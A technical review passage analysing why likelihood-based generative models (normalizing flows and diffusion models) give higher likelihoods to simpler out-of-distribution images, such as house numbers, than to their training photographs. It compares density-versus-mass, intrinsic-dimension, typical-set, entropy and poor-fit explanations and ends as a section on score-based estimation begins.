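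Their example is a model in three dimensions made of two Gaussians, whose centres are far apart:

$$p(x) = (1-\delta)\,\mathcal{N}(x;\mu_{\text{in}},\Sigma_{\text{in}}) + \delta\,\mathcal{N}(x;\mu_{\text{out}},\Sigma_{\text{out}})$$

The weight δ is tiny, so nearly all samples come from the Gaussian around μ_in, which represents the in-distribution data. Its standard deviations are σ, σ and ε, with ε much smaller than σ, so it is shaped like a thin sheet and its LID is 2. The Gaussian around μ_out represents the OOD data. Its standard deviations are ε, σ and ε, so it is shaped like a thread and its LID is 1.

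The density of a Gaussian at its centre is 1 divided by (2π)^{3/2} and by the product of its three standard deviations. For the sheet that product is σ²ε and for the thread it is σε². Multiplying by the weights and dividing one density by the other gives

$$\frac{p(\mu_{\text{out}})}{p(\mu_{\text{in}})} = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}$$

The thread has the higher density whenever ε is less than about σδ. In other words, it has to be thin enough to make up for its small weight. Take σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁹ and ε = 10⁻¹¹:

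| | Sheet (in-distribution) | Thread (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| LID | 2 | 1 |
| Density at the centre | 6.3 × 10⁹ | 6.3 × 10¹¹ |
| Volume | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Mass | almost 1 | 10⁻⁹ |

The density at the centre of the thread is 100 times higher, but only one sample in a billion comes from the thread.

The volumes in the table come from dividing each weight by the corresponding density. The weight cancels, so the volume depends only on the shape of the Gaussian:

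$$\text{vol}(\mu) \approx (2\pi)^{3/2}\,\sigma^{\text{LID}}\,\varepsilon^{3-\text{LID}} \;\propto\; \varepsilon^3\left(\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\text{LID}}$$

Each additional wide direction multiplies the volume by σ/ε, which is 10¹¹ here. This is the sense in which LID stands in for volume.

### Many collapsed directions

A thread that is a hundred billion times longer than it is thick looks contrived. It has to be that extreme because the thread and the sheet differ in only one direction. Suppose instead that the space has many dimensions and that the OOD Gaussian is thin in *k* directions in which the in-distribution Gaussian is wide. Each of those directions contributes a factor of σ/ε, so the ratio of the densities becomes about

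$$\delta\left(\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k}$$

The table shows how large σ/ε must be for the OOD Gaussian, which produces only one sample in a billion, to reach the same density as the in-distribution one.

| Collapsed directions *k* | Required σ/ε |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 1.23 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 |

With a thousand collapsed directions, the OOD region only needs to be 2% narrower in each. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, more than enough for this. The same argument works even for the 3,300-bit gap between house numbers and photographs. If the house numbers occupied a region about a tenth as wide as the photographs' region in 1,000 directions, the model could give them 2³³⁰⁰ times the density and still generate a house number only once in a billion samples.

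In his plain-language account, Kamkari calls the volume of a lower-dimensional manifold "infinitely smaller". This is true of exact manifolds, which have no thickness. For a trained model, the factor (σ/ε)^k is finite, though it can be very large.

These figures show that the effect is easy to obtain in principle, but they don't establish its size in a real model. Real images don't form two Gaussians, and a real region has more than two widths. With arbitrary widths, the factor (σ/ε)^k becomes the product, over all directions, of the in-distribution width divided by the OOD width. LID is only the number of wide directions, so regions with the same LID can differ greatly in volume. For example, if two regions both have an LID of 1,000 but one is 10% wider in each of those directions, its volume is about 10⁴¹ times larger.

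### How mass grows around a point

In the Gaussian example, a formula gives the volume. There is no such formula for a trained network, and integrating its density over a region in 3,072 dimensions is infeasible. Kamkari and colleagues therefore look for a link between LID and the probability mass in a small ball around a point, starting from the effect of adding noise to data.

*LIDL* (Tempczyk, Michaluk and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this effect with three distributions in the plane: one uniform over a square, one uniform along a line segment, and one concentrated at a single point. If we add a little Gaussian noise to each and then double the noise's standard deviation, the density in the middle of the square stays the same, because the noise brings in as many points from nearby as it carries away. On the segment the density halves, because the noise spreads the points sideways over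 twice the width. At the single point the density falls to a quarter, because the noise spreads the points twice as far in two directions.

In general, each direction across the manifold divides the density by the noise's standard deviation *s*, and each direction along it has almost no effect. The number of directions across the manifold is *d* − LID. If ρₛ is the density after adding the noise, then for small *s*

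$$\log \rho_s(x) = (\text{LID}(x) - d)\,\log s + O(1)$$

where *O*(1) stands for a term that stays bounded as *s* shrinks. The manifold may be curved. Within a distance of √*s* from *x* it departs from its tangent plane by at most some multiple of *s*, so the curvature moves points no further than the noise does. Points further away contribute almost nothing.

The next step goes from noise to balls. The mass in a ball of radius *R* is the ball's volume times the average density inside it. Averaging the density over a ball is the same as adding noise drawn uniformly from a ball of that size. In many dimensions, such noise is close to Gaussian noise with standard deviation *s* = *R*/√*d*, because nearly all of either kind lies close to a shell of radius *R*. This gives

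$$\log P(B_R(x)) \approx \log \text{vol}(B_R) + \log \rho_s(x)$$

Now let *R* grow, with *s* growing in proportion. The volume of a ball is proportional to *R^d*, so the first term rises at a rate of *d* per unit of log *R*. The second rises at a rate of LID − *d*. The sum is

$$\frac{\partial \log P(B_R(x))}{\partial \log R} \approx d + (\text{LID}(x) - d) = \text{LID}(x)$$

Kamkari and colleagues write this result with an additional constant *C*, which they do not evaluate because it depends on neither the model nor the image. *C* is zero because the two *d*s cancel. The mass in a small ball therefore grows as *R*^LID. Doubling the radius doubles the mass around a point on a curve and quadruples it around a point on a surface.

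*On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) proves the ball result directly, without replacing the ball by a Gaussian. Loaiza-Ganem also co-wrote the 2024 paper. The proof works because, inside a very small ball, the density on the manifold is nearly constant and the manifold looks like a flat disc whose volume is proportional to *R*^LID. The theorem covers several manifolds of different dimensions, as long as they are some distance apart and the density is continuous and positive at *x*.

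Leung and colleagues also close a gap in the argument from noise. A bounded term can keep fluctuating as *s* shrinks, which would prevent the slope from converging. They prove that the term's rate of change goes to zero, which rules this out.

### Which scale, and which density?

The theorem assumes that the distribution lies exactly on its manifolds, which is never true of the density of a flow or diffusion model. If a ball around any point of a flow became smaller than the thickness of the model's density, its mass would scale as *R^d*, and the LID would be 3,072 everywhere. The ball must therefore be small compared with the region's wide directions but large compared with its thin ones.

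Tempczyk and colleagues make the same point about noise, whose standard deviation acts as a minimum thickness, so that directions thinner than it drop out of the count. At the centre of a single Gaussian with standard deviations σ₁ to σ_d, one can work out the count exactly:

$$\text{LID}_s = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2 + s^2}$$

A direction much wider than the noise adds almost 1 to the LID, and a direction much thinner than the noise adds almost 0. The thread in the earlier example has an LID of 1 when *s* = 10⁻⁵ and 3 when *s* = 10⁻¹⁵.

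The growth rate alone also can't determine how much mass a point has around it. It can even suggest the wrong answer, because for a radius below 1 a higher power of *R* is a *smaller* number. To compare two points one needs a starting value, and the model's density provides it. Suppose the region around *x* has density *p* and thickness ε, and that the ball is larger than ε. (In many dimensions it should be larger than ε√*d*, to contain the region's whole cross-section.) The part of the region inside the ball extends about *R* in each wide direction and ε in each thin one. The mass is then

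$$P(B_R(x)) \;\propto\; p\,R^{\text{LID}}\,\varepsilon^{d-\text{LID}} \;=\; p\,\varepsilon^{d}\left(\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\text{LID}}$$

up to a factor that depends only on *d* and LID. This combines the volume formula from the Gaussian example with the growth rate. At a fixed density and thickness, a higher LID means more mass, because *R*/ε is greater than 1.

The two Gaussians show how the comparison changes with the radius:

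| Radius *R* | Mass around the sheet's centre | Mass around the thread's centre |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10⁻¹³ |

The smallest ball fits inside either the sheet or the thread, so the mass it contains depends only on the density there, and it contains 100 times more mass in the thread. As the radius increases, the mass around the sheet grows faster. It overtakes the mass around the thread at a radius of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, and at 10⁻³ it is more than half a million times larger.

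Kamkari and colleagues conclude that the mass around a point should be large if and only if both the density and the growth rate are large. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it isn't always true. Because mass is a product, a high enough density can make up for a low LID. For the thread to hold as much mass as the sheet, its density would have to be 10¹¹ times the sheet's instead of 100 times. The geometry allows this, and we can rule it out for real OOD images only because we observe that the model doesn't generate them.

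### Why the paradox runs in one direction

To apply the argument to images, Kamkari and colleagues distinguish three manifolds, each of which may be a union of several. The training data lie around ℳ_in and the OOD data around ℳ_out, and they assume that these two manifolds don't overlap. The model's own manifold, ℳ_θ, is roughly the region where its density is high. An ideal model would have ℳ_θ equal to ℳ_in. The paradox arises when ℳ_θ also includes ℳ_out.

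Training does little to prevent this when ℳ_out is low-dimensional. In the Gaussian example, removing the thread would raise the model's density at each training image by a factor of 1/(1 − δ). The average log-likelihood would improve by only about δ, or a billionth of a nat (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A model can therefore fit the training data almost perfectly and still have a very high density somewhere it shouldn't. Flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels that house numbers share, which helps explain why the misplaced density falls on real house numbers.

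Now swap the shapes, so that the training data form the thread and the OOD data form the sheet. The ratio of the densities becomes

$$\frac{p(\mu_{\text{out}})}{p(\mu_{\text{in}})} = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}$$

With the same numbers as before, the density on the OOD data is 10⁻²⁰ times the density on the training data. To make the two equal, the model would have to give the OOD data all but about one part in 10¹¹ of its probability mass. It would then generate almost nothing else, and the log-likelihood of the training data would fall by about 25 nats. Training would quickly correct this. If the sheet and the thread differed in a thousand directions instead of one, the log-likelihood would fall a thousand times as much.

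This is why the argument predicts the paradox only when the OOD data are simpler than the training data. A model of photographs can assign high density to house numbers because that density carries so little probability mass, but a model of house numbers can't do the same for photographs. The experiments with swapped datasets are consistent with this. The argument shows only that the paradox can happen in such cases, not that a model must assign high density to every simpler dataset. The diffusion model trained on Fashion-MNIST, for example, doesn't do so for Omniglot.

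The argument also implies that the effect should grow with the number of dimensions, because each collapsed direction multiplies the density ratio. Kim and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained flows on images reduced to fewer components. The table gives the AUROC of the likelihood on four more tasks.

| Task | 1,024 components | 256 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN | 0.231 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
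| CelebA vs. SVHN | 0.121 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
| SVHN vs. CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.949 | 0.852 |
| SVHN vs. CelebA | 0.998 | 0.972 | 0.948 |

With more components, the likelihood gets worse at detecting OOD data that are simpler than the training data and better at detecting OOD data that are more complex. We would expect both trends if extra dimensions push the densities of simple and complex images further apart. The evidence is indirect, because removing components also removes detail from the images, and Kim and colleagues explain the trends by entropy rather than LID.

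Estimates of the datasets' intrinsic dimensions fit the argument less well. Kim and colleagues quote estimates of 26 for CIFAR-10 and 19 for SVHN by one method, and 11 and 7 by another. SVHN has the lower dimension either way, as the argument requires. But if only seven directions separated the two datasets, each would have to contribute a factor of about 2⁴⁷¹ to produce a gap of 3,300 bits, and sets of images with 256 levels per pixel value can't differ that much in width. Either the true dimensions are far higher, or most of the gap comes from smaller differences in width that LID doesn't count. Kim and colleagues note that both methods tend to underestimate high dimensions. The estimates are also for the data, not for the model's density around SVHN images.

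### Images that samplers miss

If high density and low mass can go together, there should be images with much higher likelihood than anything a model generates, and not only in other datasets. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) searches for such images in diffusion models. An ordinary sampler follows the score and adds a little random noise at each step. The paper's sampler does the same until it reaches a chosen noise level, then follows the score without adding noise. This would lead exactly to the most likely image given the noisy image at that level if the data were Gaussian, but it is an approximation for real images.

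The resulting images almost always have a higher likelihood than ordinary samples. When the sampler stops adding noise early, the images are blank. When it stops at a moderate noise level, they resemble cartoon drawings, even though the training data contain no cartoons. When it stops late, they are blurry photographs. On a dataset of faces at 256 by 256 pixels, the model's likelihood estimates correlated at 97% with the amount of information in an image, measured by the size of its PNG file.

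Karczewski and colleagues report that a regular sampler never returns such high-likelihood images in practice. The mass argument suggests that this is because random noise moves samples toward the regions with the most volume, while without the noise they would move toward the nearest density peak. The experiment confirms that diffusion models have high-density regions with negligible mass, and that simple images lie in them. It doesn't show that low dimension is the reason, since the team didn't measure LID.

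### When real images are missed too

The likelihoods of generated images are a problem for the mass argument. The MNIST flow of Kamkari and colleagues gives images of clothing lower likelihoods than real digits but higher likelihoods than generated digits. The flow must therefore put very little mass on images as likely as real digits and rarely generate them, even though it was trained to imitate real digits. If it had learned the distribution perfectly, real and generated digits would have the same range of likelihoods.

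Kamkari and colleagues accept that generated images may have even more mass around them than real ones. Drawing on work by Schirrmeister and colleagues, they suggest a cause for flows. Their flows split off some of the noise values early, and these encode fine detail such as sharp edges. Running the flow backwards on a natural image gives values very close to zero, where the Gaussian density is highest, but when the flow generates an image, it draws them with a standard deviation of 1. Each value at zero adds half a nat to the log-likelihood compared with the average random draw, so a thousand of them would add about 720 bits.

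For diffusion models, they have no explanation and call the question open. Low mass in absolute terms can't mark an image as OOD, because real in-distribution images may also have little mass around them. A detector built on this argument has to compare images with one another, and it works only if the model places clearly more mass around in-distribution images than around OOD ones.

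## Do rival explanations account for the paradox better?

No rival explanation clearly does better than the mass argument, and two are versions of it. The rival explanations are that images of house numbers fall outside the model's typical set, that densities depend on the choice of coordinates, that simple datasets have low entropy, and that the models fit their data badly. Poor fit is harder to dismiss than Kamkari and colleagues suggest.

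### Typical sets

The code length of an image *x* is −log *p*(*x*), and its average over the model's own samples is the model's entropy *H*. The typical set contains every input whose code length is within some small ε of *H*.

For a standard Gaussian in *d* dimensions, the code length at distance *r* from the centre is a constant plus *r*²/2, so the condition becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left|r^2 - d\right| \le \varepsilon$$

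The typical set is therefore a shell of radius √*d*. In 3,072 dimensions the radius is 55.4, and samples' distances from the centre have a standard deviation of only 0.7. Density falls with distance as e^(−*r*²/2), but the volume of a thin shell grows as *r*^(*d*−1), so their product is largest near *r* = √*d*. The centre is far from typical because its code length is 1,536 nats below the average.

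Choi et al. and Nalisnick et al. both considered whether deep models behave the same way. Of the inputs tried on a Fashion-MNIST model, an all-black image had the highest density, although the model never generates all-black images.

Nalisnick and colleagues built their typicality test on this idea. The batch version compares the average code length of several images with an estimate of *H*, using a tolerance set by resampling held-out in-distribution images. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of SVHN images and all batches of ten SVHN images, but only 1% of CIFAR-10 batches.

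The test fails when OOD images have likelihoods close to those of the training data. Under a Glow trained on CelebA, the average likelihood of CIFAR-10 photographs was closer to the training average than that of new faces was, so no tolerance could have accepted the faces and rejected the photographs. *The Signal in the Noise* applied the test to single images with a more recent continuous flow trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 0.790 against SVHN and 0.421 against CelebA. CIFAR-10's likelihoods vary so widely that the test flags its plainest photographs before most SVHN house numbers.

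Typicality explains the second half of the paradox, the missing samples, in the same way as the mass argument. Both rely on the dense region having too little volume. But typicality doesn't explain why the density there is high. It also doesn't distinguish between two images with the same likelihood, even if the regions around them have different shapes.

The models' typical sets also don't seem to contain the training images. Choi and colleagues used Glow to map images from CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA to noise vectors, then measured how far those vectors were from the origin. The average distances ranged from 42 to 54, whereas samples lie at 55.4, so even 54 is two standard deviations too close. Nalisnick and colleagues found that their test worked markedly better when they estimated *H* from training images than from the model's samples. If the model had matched its training data, the two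 estimates would have agreed. The better version of the test therefore measures departures from the usual likelihood of the training data rather than from the model's typical set.

Choi and colleagues themselves thought it "premature" to explain the failure on SVHN by the difference between density and mass alone, because the ensemble score WAIC separated SVHN perfectly without accounting for volume. This objection has since weakened, because Nalisnick and colleagues could not replicate the WAIC results, and an ensemble of five continuous flows in *The Signal in the Noise* scored only 0.332 on the same task.

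### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the fact that density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. An invertible change of coordinates, like a flow, lowers the density wherever it stretches space, so it can change which of two points has the higher density.

The effect can be very large for images. A common preprocessing step, which Kamkari and colleagues use for their flows, replaces each pixel value *x* between 0 and 1 with its logit, log(*x*/(1 − *x*)). The logit stretches the scale by a factor of 4 at *x* = 0.5 and by about 101 at *x* = 0.99. Switching to logits therefore raises the density of a mid-grey image relative to a nearly white one by a factor of about 25 per value, or about 14,300 bits over 3,072 values. This is more than four times the gap between house numbers and photographs.

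A perfect flow could map the data to a uniform distribution on a cube. Every image would have the same density in those coordinates, so even a perfect model's likelihood would contain no information about outliers.

According to Kamkari and colleagues, Le Lan and Dinh argue that this dependence causes the paradox. Kim and Yoon read Le Lan and Dinh as making a weaker claim, that the paradox can arise even when the model is perfect. The weaker claim is sound, but the stronger one doesn't fit the experiments. PixelCNN still shows the reversal, even though it gives each digital image an actual probability, which doesn't change if we relabel the pixel levels.

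This problem affects the mass argument less, because a region keeps its probability mass when we stretch it. The dimension of an exact manifold also stays the same. But a small ball in one set of coordinates is an ellipsoid in another, so the mass near a point and an LID measured at a finite scale both depend on the coordinates.

### Entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, who later co-wrote the 2024 paper, explained the paradox by entropy in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-based OOD Detection* (2021). Let *P* be the training distribution, *Q* the OOD distribution and *p* the model. The average code length of data from *Q* is the entropy of *Q* plus the extra cost of using the wrong model, so E_Q[log *p*] = −*H*(*Q*) − KL(*Q*‖*p*). Subtracting this from the same expression for *P* gives the identity that Kim and Yoon take as their starting point:

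$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p] = \mathrm{KL}(Q\|p) - \mathrm{KL}(P\|p) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

The paradox appears when the left side is negative. If the model fits well, KL(*P*‖*p*) is small, so the sign depends on whether the entropy gap *H*(*P*) − *H*(*Q*) exceeds the mismatch KL(*Q*‖*p*).

The 2018 Glow models give rough sizes for these terms. A CIFAR-10 photograph takes about 10,640 bits under the Glow trained on CIFAR-10, which is *H*(*P*) plus KL(*P*‖*p*). An image of a house number takes about 6,320 bits under a Glow trained on house numbers, which we can use to estimate *H*(*Q*). It takes about 1,020 bits more under the CIFAR-10 model, which estimates KL(*Q*‖*p*). The left side is then 1,020 + 6,320 − 10,640, or −3,300 bits.

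This is nearly the mass argument in logarithms. Entropy is the logarithm of the volume that a distribution effectively occupies. If the model's mass on house numbers is 2⁻ᵏ, then KL(*Q*‖*p*) is roughly *k* bits, so the earlier estimate of 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ corresponds to about 1020 bits. The formula for E_Q[log *p*] is therefore roughly the logarithmic form of density equals mass divided by volume.

Kamkari and colleagues acknowledge that the entropy account partly agrees with theirs, and differ mainly in using dimension to measure complexity. Entropy is a better measure of volume than LID. For a Gaussian, it is a constant plus the sum of the logarithms of all the widths, so it includes the differences in width that LID misses. But entropy describes a whole dataset, so a detector that receives one image cannot compute it, although it can estimate the LID at that image.

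### Adding entropy on purpose

If low entropy causes the reversal, raising the entropy of the OOD images should undo it. Kim and Yoon tested this by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to SVHN images only, then scoring them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The AUROC rose steadily with σ and was close to 1 once σ exceeded about 0.01, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

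They also prove that with this noise, the average log-likelihood of the in-distribution data exceeds that of the noisy OOD data by at least

$$\frac{d}{2}\log\left(e^{2H(Q)/d} + 2\pi e\,\sigma^2\right) - H(P) - \mathrm{KL}(P\|p)$$

The first term is a lower bound on the entropy of the noisy images. The bound on the gap leaves out the noisy images' mismatch with the model, which can only increase the gap. With the 2018 code lengths, this bound becomes positive at σ ≈ 0.01, or about 2.5 pixel levels, which agrees well with the experiment. At that noise level, the entropy term alone is enough to restore the right order on average, regardless of how well the model fits house numbers.

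A real detector can't add noise only to OOD images, because it hasn't yet identified them. Kim and Yoon therefore propose Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), which adds more noise to images that look less like the training set. A ResNet-152, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, turns each image into a feature vector. SPEM finds the highest cosine similarity λ between the test image's vector and those of the training images, adds noise with standard deviation (1 − λ)α to the test image, and uses the flow's likelihood of the noisy image as the score. A second version, SPEM-noise, gives the flow only noise with that standard deviation.

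| Task | Likelihood | SPEM | SPEM-noise | λ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 vs. SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 vs. CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Fashion-MNIST vs. MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |

Kim and Yoon conclude from the success of SPEM-noise that entropy, not image content, governs how the flow orders its inputs. They show that when the flow orders the original images wrongly, removing those images can improve the result by removing the wrong order too. This requires sufficiently weak noise and smoothness assumptions about the flow.

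But the noise result is less striking than it sounds, because the strength of the noise already encodes λ. The flow gives stronger noise a lower likelihood, so the score mostly recovers λ. The similarity alone matches or beats SPEM on nine of the ten tasks in the study, and Kim and Yoon do not claim otherwise.

They also ran a test with artificial values of λ that separate the datasets only moderately (AUROC about 0.76). On SVHN vs. CIFAR-10, SPEM raised the AUROC to 0.816, so the flow contributed something. But the flow's plain likelihood scores 0.997 on that task, so adding noise makes detection worse when the similarity signal is poor. The experiment with noise on SVHN alone is much better evidence for the entropy account than the detector is.

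### Could a house number come from CIFAR-10?

Kamkari and colleagues object that the typical-set, coordinate and entropy accounts all assume, sometimes implicitly, that the training and OOD images overlap. They assume no overlap, and find it extremely plausible that no image could belong to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Citing Le Lan and Dinh, they argue that overlap would make OOD detection ill-posed, presumably because an image that could come from either source has no correct label. Nalisnick and colleagues do assume overlap for one pair of datasets, treating CIFAR-10 as a subset of CIFAR-100 to explain why their test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each.

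The assumption that the two sets are disjoint matters a great deal. If it holds, the true density of CIFAR-10 is zero at every house number, and a perfect model would never show the paradox. But suppose one in a billion images from CIFAR-10's source were a house number like those in SVHN. A perfect code would need about 30 extra bits to indicate that an image was one of these, so by the estimates above, a house number would take about 6,350 bits and a photograph up to 10,640. A perfect model would then show the paradox, with a larger gap than the actual Glow has. Glow's likelihood for house numbers would be too low, rather than too high as it is if the sets are disjoint.

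CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, too few to tell whether the true rate of house numbers is zero or one in a billion. An overlap that small would hardly make detection ill-posed, since a detector that rejected every house number would be wrong about one in-distribution image in a billion. This weakens the objection to the rival accounts, at least for tasks such as CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN.

### Poor fit

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath blame the model for the paradox, although their 2021 paper gave the geometric account its basic idea of high density with little mass. Kamkari and colleagues and *The Signal in the Noise* both describe them as attributing the paradox to estimation error. Kim and Yoon instead cite the paper, along with Le Lan and Dinh's, as showing that the paradox can arise with a perfect model. The two readings are compatible if the claim about a perfect model applies to the case where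 the image sets overlap.

Kamkari's team deny that a poor fit to the training data causes the paradox, but their own assumption implies that the model is wrong somewhere. If the true density at images of house numbers is zero, any high density the model assigns there is an error, and they accept that the model departs from the truth on a set of small volume.

Their evidence comes from comparing generated images with OOD images. The model fits its own samples perfectly by definition, so if a poor fit to real images caused the paradox, it should disappear in this comparison. The table gives the AUROC for likelihood alone and for the dual-threshold rule, which also requires a high LID.

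| Model and task | Likelihood, test images | Likelihood, generated | Dual threshold, test images | Dual threshold, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, Fashion-MNIST vs. MNIST | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.951 | 0.999 |
| Flow, MNIST vs. Fashion-MNIST | 1.000 | 0.007 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Flow, CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN | 0.063 | 0.014 | 0.936 | 0.950 |
| Flow, CelebA vs. CIFAR-10 | 0.921 | 0.948 | 0.939 | 0.967 |
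| Diffusion, CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN | 0.064 | 0.000 | 0.944 | 0.987 |
| Diffusion, Tiny ImageNet vs. CelebA | 0.895 | 0.012 | 0.895 | 0.919 |
| Diffusion, SVHN vs. CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.774 | 0.996 | 0.833 |

On most tasks the reversal is worse with generated images than with test images, so it doesn't depend on a mismatch between the two. The second result for CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN also supports the geometric account. When every house number has a higher likelihood than every generated image, a likelihood threshold can't help, so the 0.987 must come from LID. The diffusion model's density appears to extend in fewer directions around house numbers than around its own samples.

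But the same results are direct evidence of poor fit. If the fit were perfect, a real image would have a higher likelihood than a generated one half the time. The MNIST flow gives clothing likelihoods between those of real and generated digits, and the scores of 1.000 and 0.007 imply that a real digit has a higher likelihood than a generated one at least 99% of the time. The same reasoning gives at least 88% for the diffusion model trained on Tiny ImageNet.

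LID shows the same mismatch. Under the MNIST flow, real digits have a lower estimated LID than clothing in 99.4% of comparisons, as expected for simpler images. Likelihood can't account for the 0.999 in the table, so generated digits must have a *higher* LID than clothing almost every time. Compared with the flow's own samples, real digits therefore have high density and low LID, which is how the geometric account describes OOD images.

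A model can have this defect and still score well on its training objective. Suppose the model is a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and the real data are a Gaussian 5% narrower in every direction. The mismatch lowers the average log-likelihood by only about 11 bits, while a CIFAR-10 photograph takes over 10,000 bits to encode. Yet a real data point has a higher likelihood than a generated one 99.8% of the time. Choi and colleagues found that real images were closer to the origin than samples, which is consistent with this example.

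Some of the diffusion results on generated images are in doubt. For a comparison with other detectors, Kamkari and colleagues repeated several tasks on subsamples of 512 images instead of the usual 32,768 to save computation. The likelihood scores should have stayed about the same.

| Diffusion model, generated images | Full set | Subsample of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST vs. Fashion-MNIST | 0.000 | 0.843 |
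| MNIST vs. Omniglot | 0.000 | 0.925 |
| Fashion-MNIST vs. Omniglot | 0.000 | 0.777 |
| CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| SVHN vs. CIFAR-10 | 0.774 | 0.806 |

With 512 images, the sampling error of an AUROC is at most about 0.02, so chance can't explain the first three rows. The paper doesn't explain them either, so it is unclear whether diffusion models of greyscale images really give their own samples such low likelihoods. The CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN result holds in both sets, and the flow scores agree throughout.

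In the subsample, the dual threshold also does worse than other diffusion detectors on several tasks. On Fashion-MNIST vs. MNIST it scores 0.880, compared with 0.994 for a method based on reconstruction errors. Kamkari and colleagues suspect that their LID estimates for diffusion models are not accurate enough.

The generated samples therefore don't refute the poor-fit account. They rule out a version in which the paradox comes only from a mismatch between real and generated images, but they also show that such a mismatch exists. Model error and the geometry of simple images both contribute to the paradox. If house numbers lie outside CIFAR-10's true distribution, the high density the model assigns them is an error, but one that barely raises the training loss.

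## How is local intrinsic dimension measured from a trained model?

Kamkari and colleagues estimate the LID at an image from the trained network, without drawing samples. For a flow, they count the directions that the network does not shrink almost to zero. For a diffusion model, they count the directions in which the score has almost no component. Both counts need a cutoff for "almost zero", and detection on colour images depends heavily on the cutoff.

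### Why nearest neighbours don't help

Older estimators of intrinsic dimension work from samples. One of the simplest is local principal component analysis (LPCA), which Fukunaga and Olsen proposed in 1971. It takes the nearest neighbours of a point in a dataset, finds the directions in which they vary, and counts those with non-negligible variance. Close neighbours on a smooth surface lie almost in a plane, so LPCA counts two directions.

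Applying this to an image of a house number under a CIFAR-10 model would require samples from the model that lie close to that image, but the model never generates any. The training images can't replace them, because the nearest ones are photographs some distance away, and their spread gives no information about the density around the house number. Other house numbers wouldn't work either, because a detector doesn't have them in advance and they would give the dimension of SVHN rather than that of the model's density.

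Neighbour-based methods also do badly in high dimensions even when samples are available, which is why Tempczyk and colleagues turned to learned densities. In *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, Osada (2026) gave LPCA 200 neighbours per point on a flat manifold of 900 dimensions. The average error was 891, so the estimate was about 9. No estimate based on the span of 200 neighbours could have reached 900, because 200 points vary in at most 199 directions.

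### Counting the directions a flow stretches

The singular values of a flow's Jacobian *J* are the factors by which the flow stretches or squeezes a set of perpendicular directions. If a singular value were zero, the flow would flatten that direction, so the image could not vary along it. The LID would then be the rank of *J*, which is the number of nonzero singular values.

Formally this number is always *d*, because a flow is invertible and an invertible map cannot flatten anything. But a flow trained on data near a low-dimensional manifold has to pack a *d*-dimensional cloud of noise into a very thin region, so it squeezes many directions almost to nothing. On a computer with limited precision, a strong enough squeeze looks the same as flattening, because two noise vectors that differ only in that direction give the same image after rounding. Kamkari and colleagues therefore use a numerical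 rank, which counts only the singular values above a cutoff τ:

$$\widehat{\text{LID}}_{\text{flow}}(x) = \#\{\,i : \sigma_i(J) > \tau\,\}$$

A flow that generates only the sheet from the earlier Gaussian example can multiply the three noise values by 1, 1 and 10⁻¹¹. These multipliers are its singular values. Two of them exceed a cutoff of 10⁻⁵, so the LID is 2. For a flow that generates only the thread, the singular values are 10⁻¹¹, 1 and 10⁻¹¹, so the LID is 1. The cutoff sets the scale of the measurement, much as the standard deviation of the added noise did.

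The rounding argument may not apply strictly to the flows in the 2024 experiments. Kamkari and colleagues tried Glow but switched to a flow with spline-based coupling layers, partly because Glow's samples contained artefacts and partly because the new flow could turn OOD images into noise and back without visible loss. They checked this with SVHN images on a flow trained on CelebA. If the flow is invertible in practice, its rank is low only relative to the chosen τ.

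The likelihood also depends on the singular values, because its volume term log |det *J*| is the sum of their logarithms. Shrinking a singular value raises the density and, once the value drops below τ, lowers the LID. Because the likelihood and the LID both depend on the same singular values, they are not independent evidence about an image.

The Jacobian is also not purely local, so an estimate based on it can depend partly on data far from the image. Tempczyk, Garncarek and colleagues (2025), in *A Wiener Process Perspective on Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation Methods*, illustrate this with 10,000 points from a standard Gaussian on a line. A flow can model these points by leaving the noise unchanged. Adding another 10,000 points centred at 100 forces the flow to stretch space to reach both groups, which changes its Jacobian, even though the density around the first group keeps its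 shape and only halves in height.

### Counting the directions in which the score points

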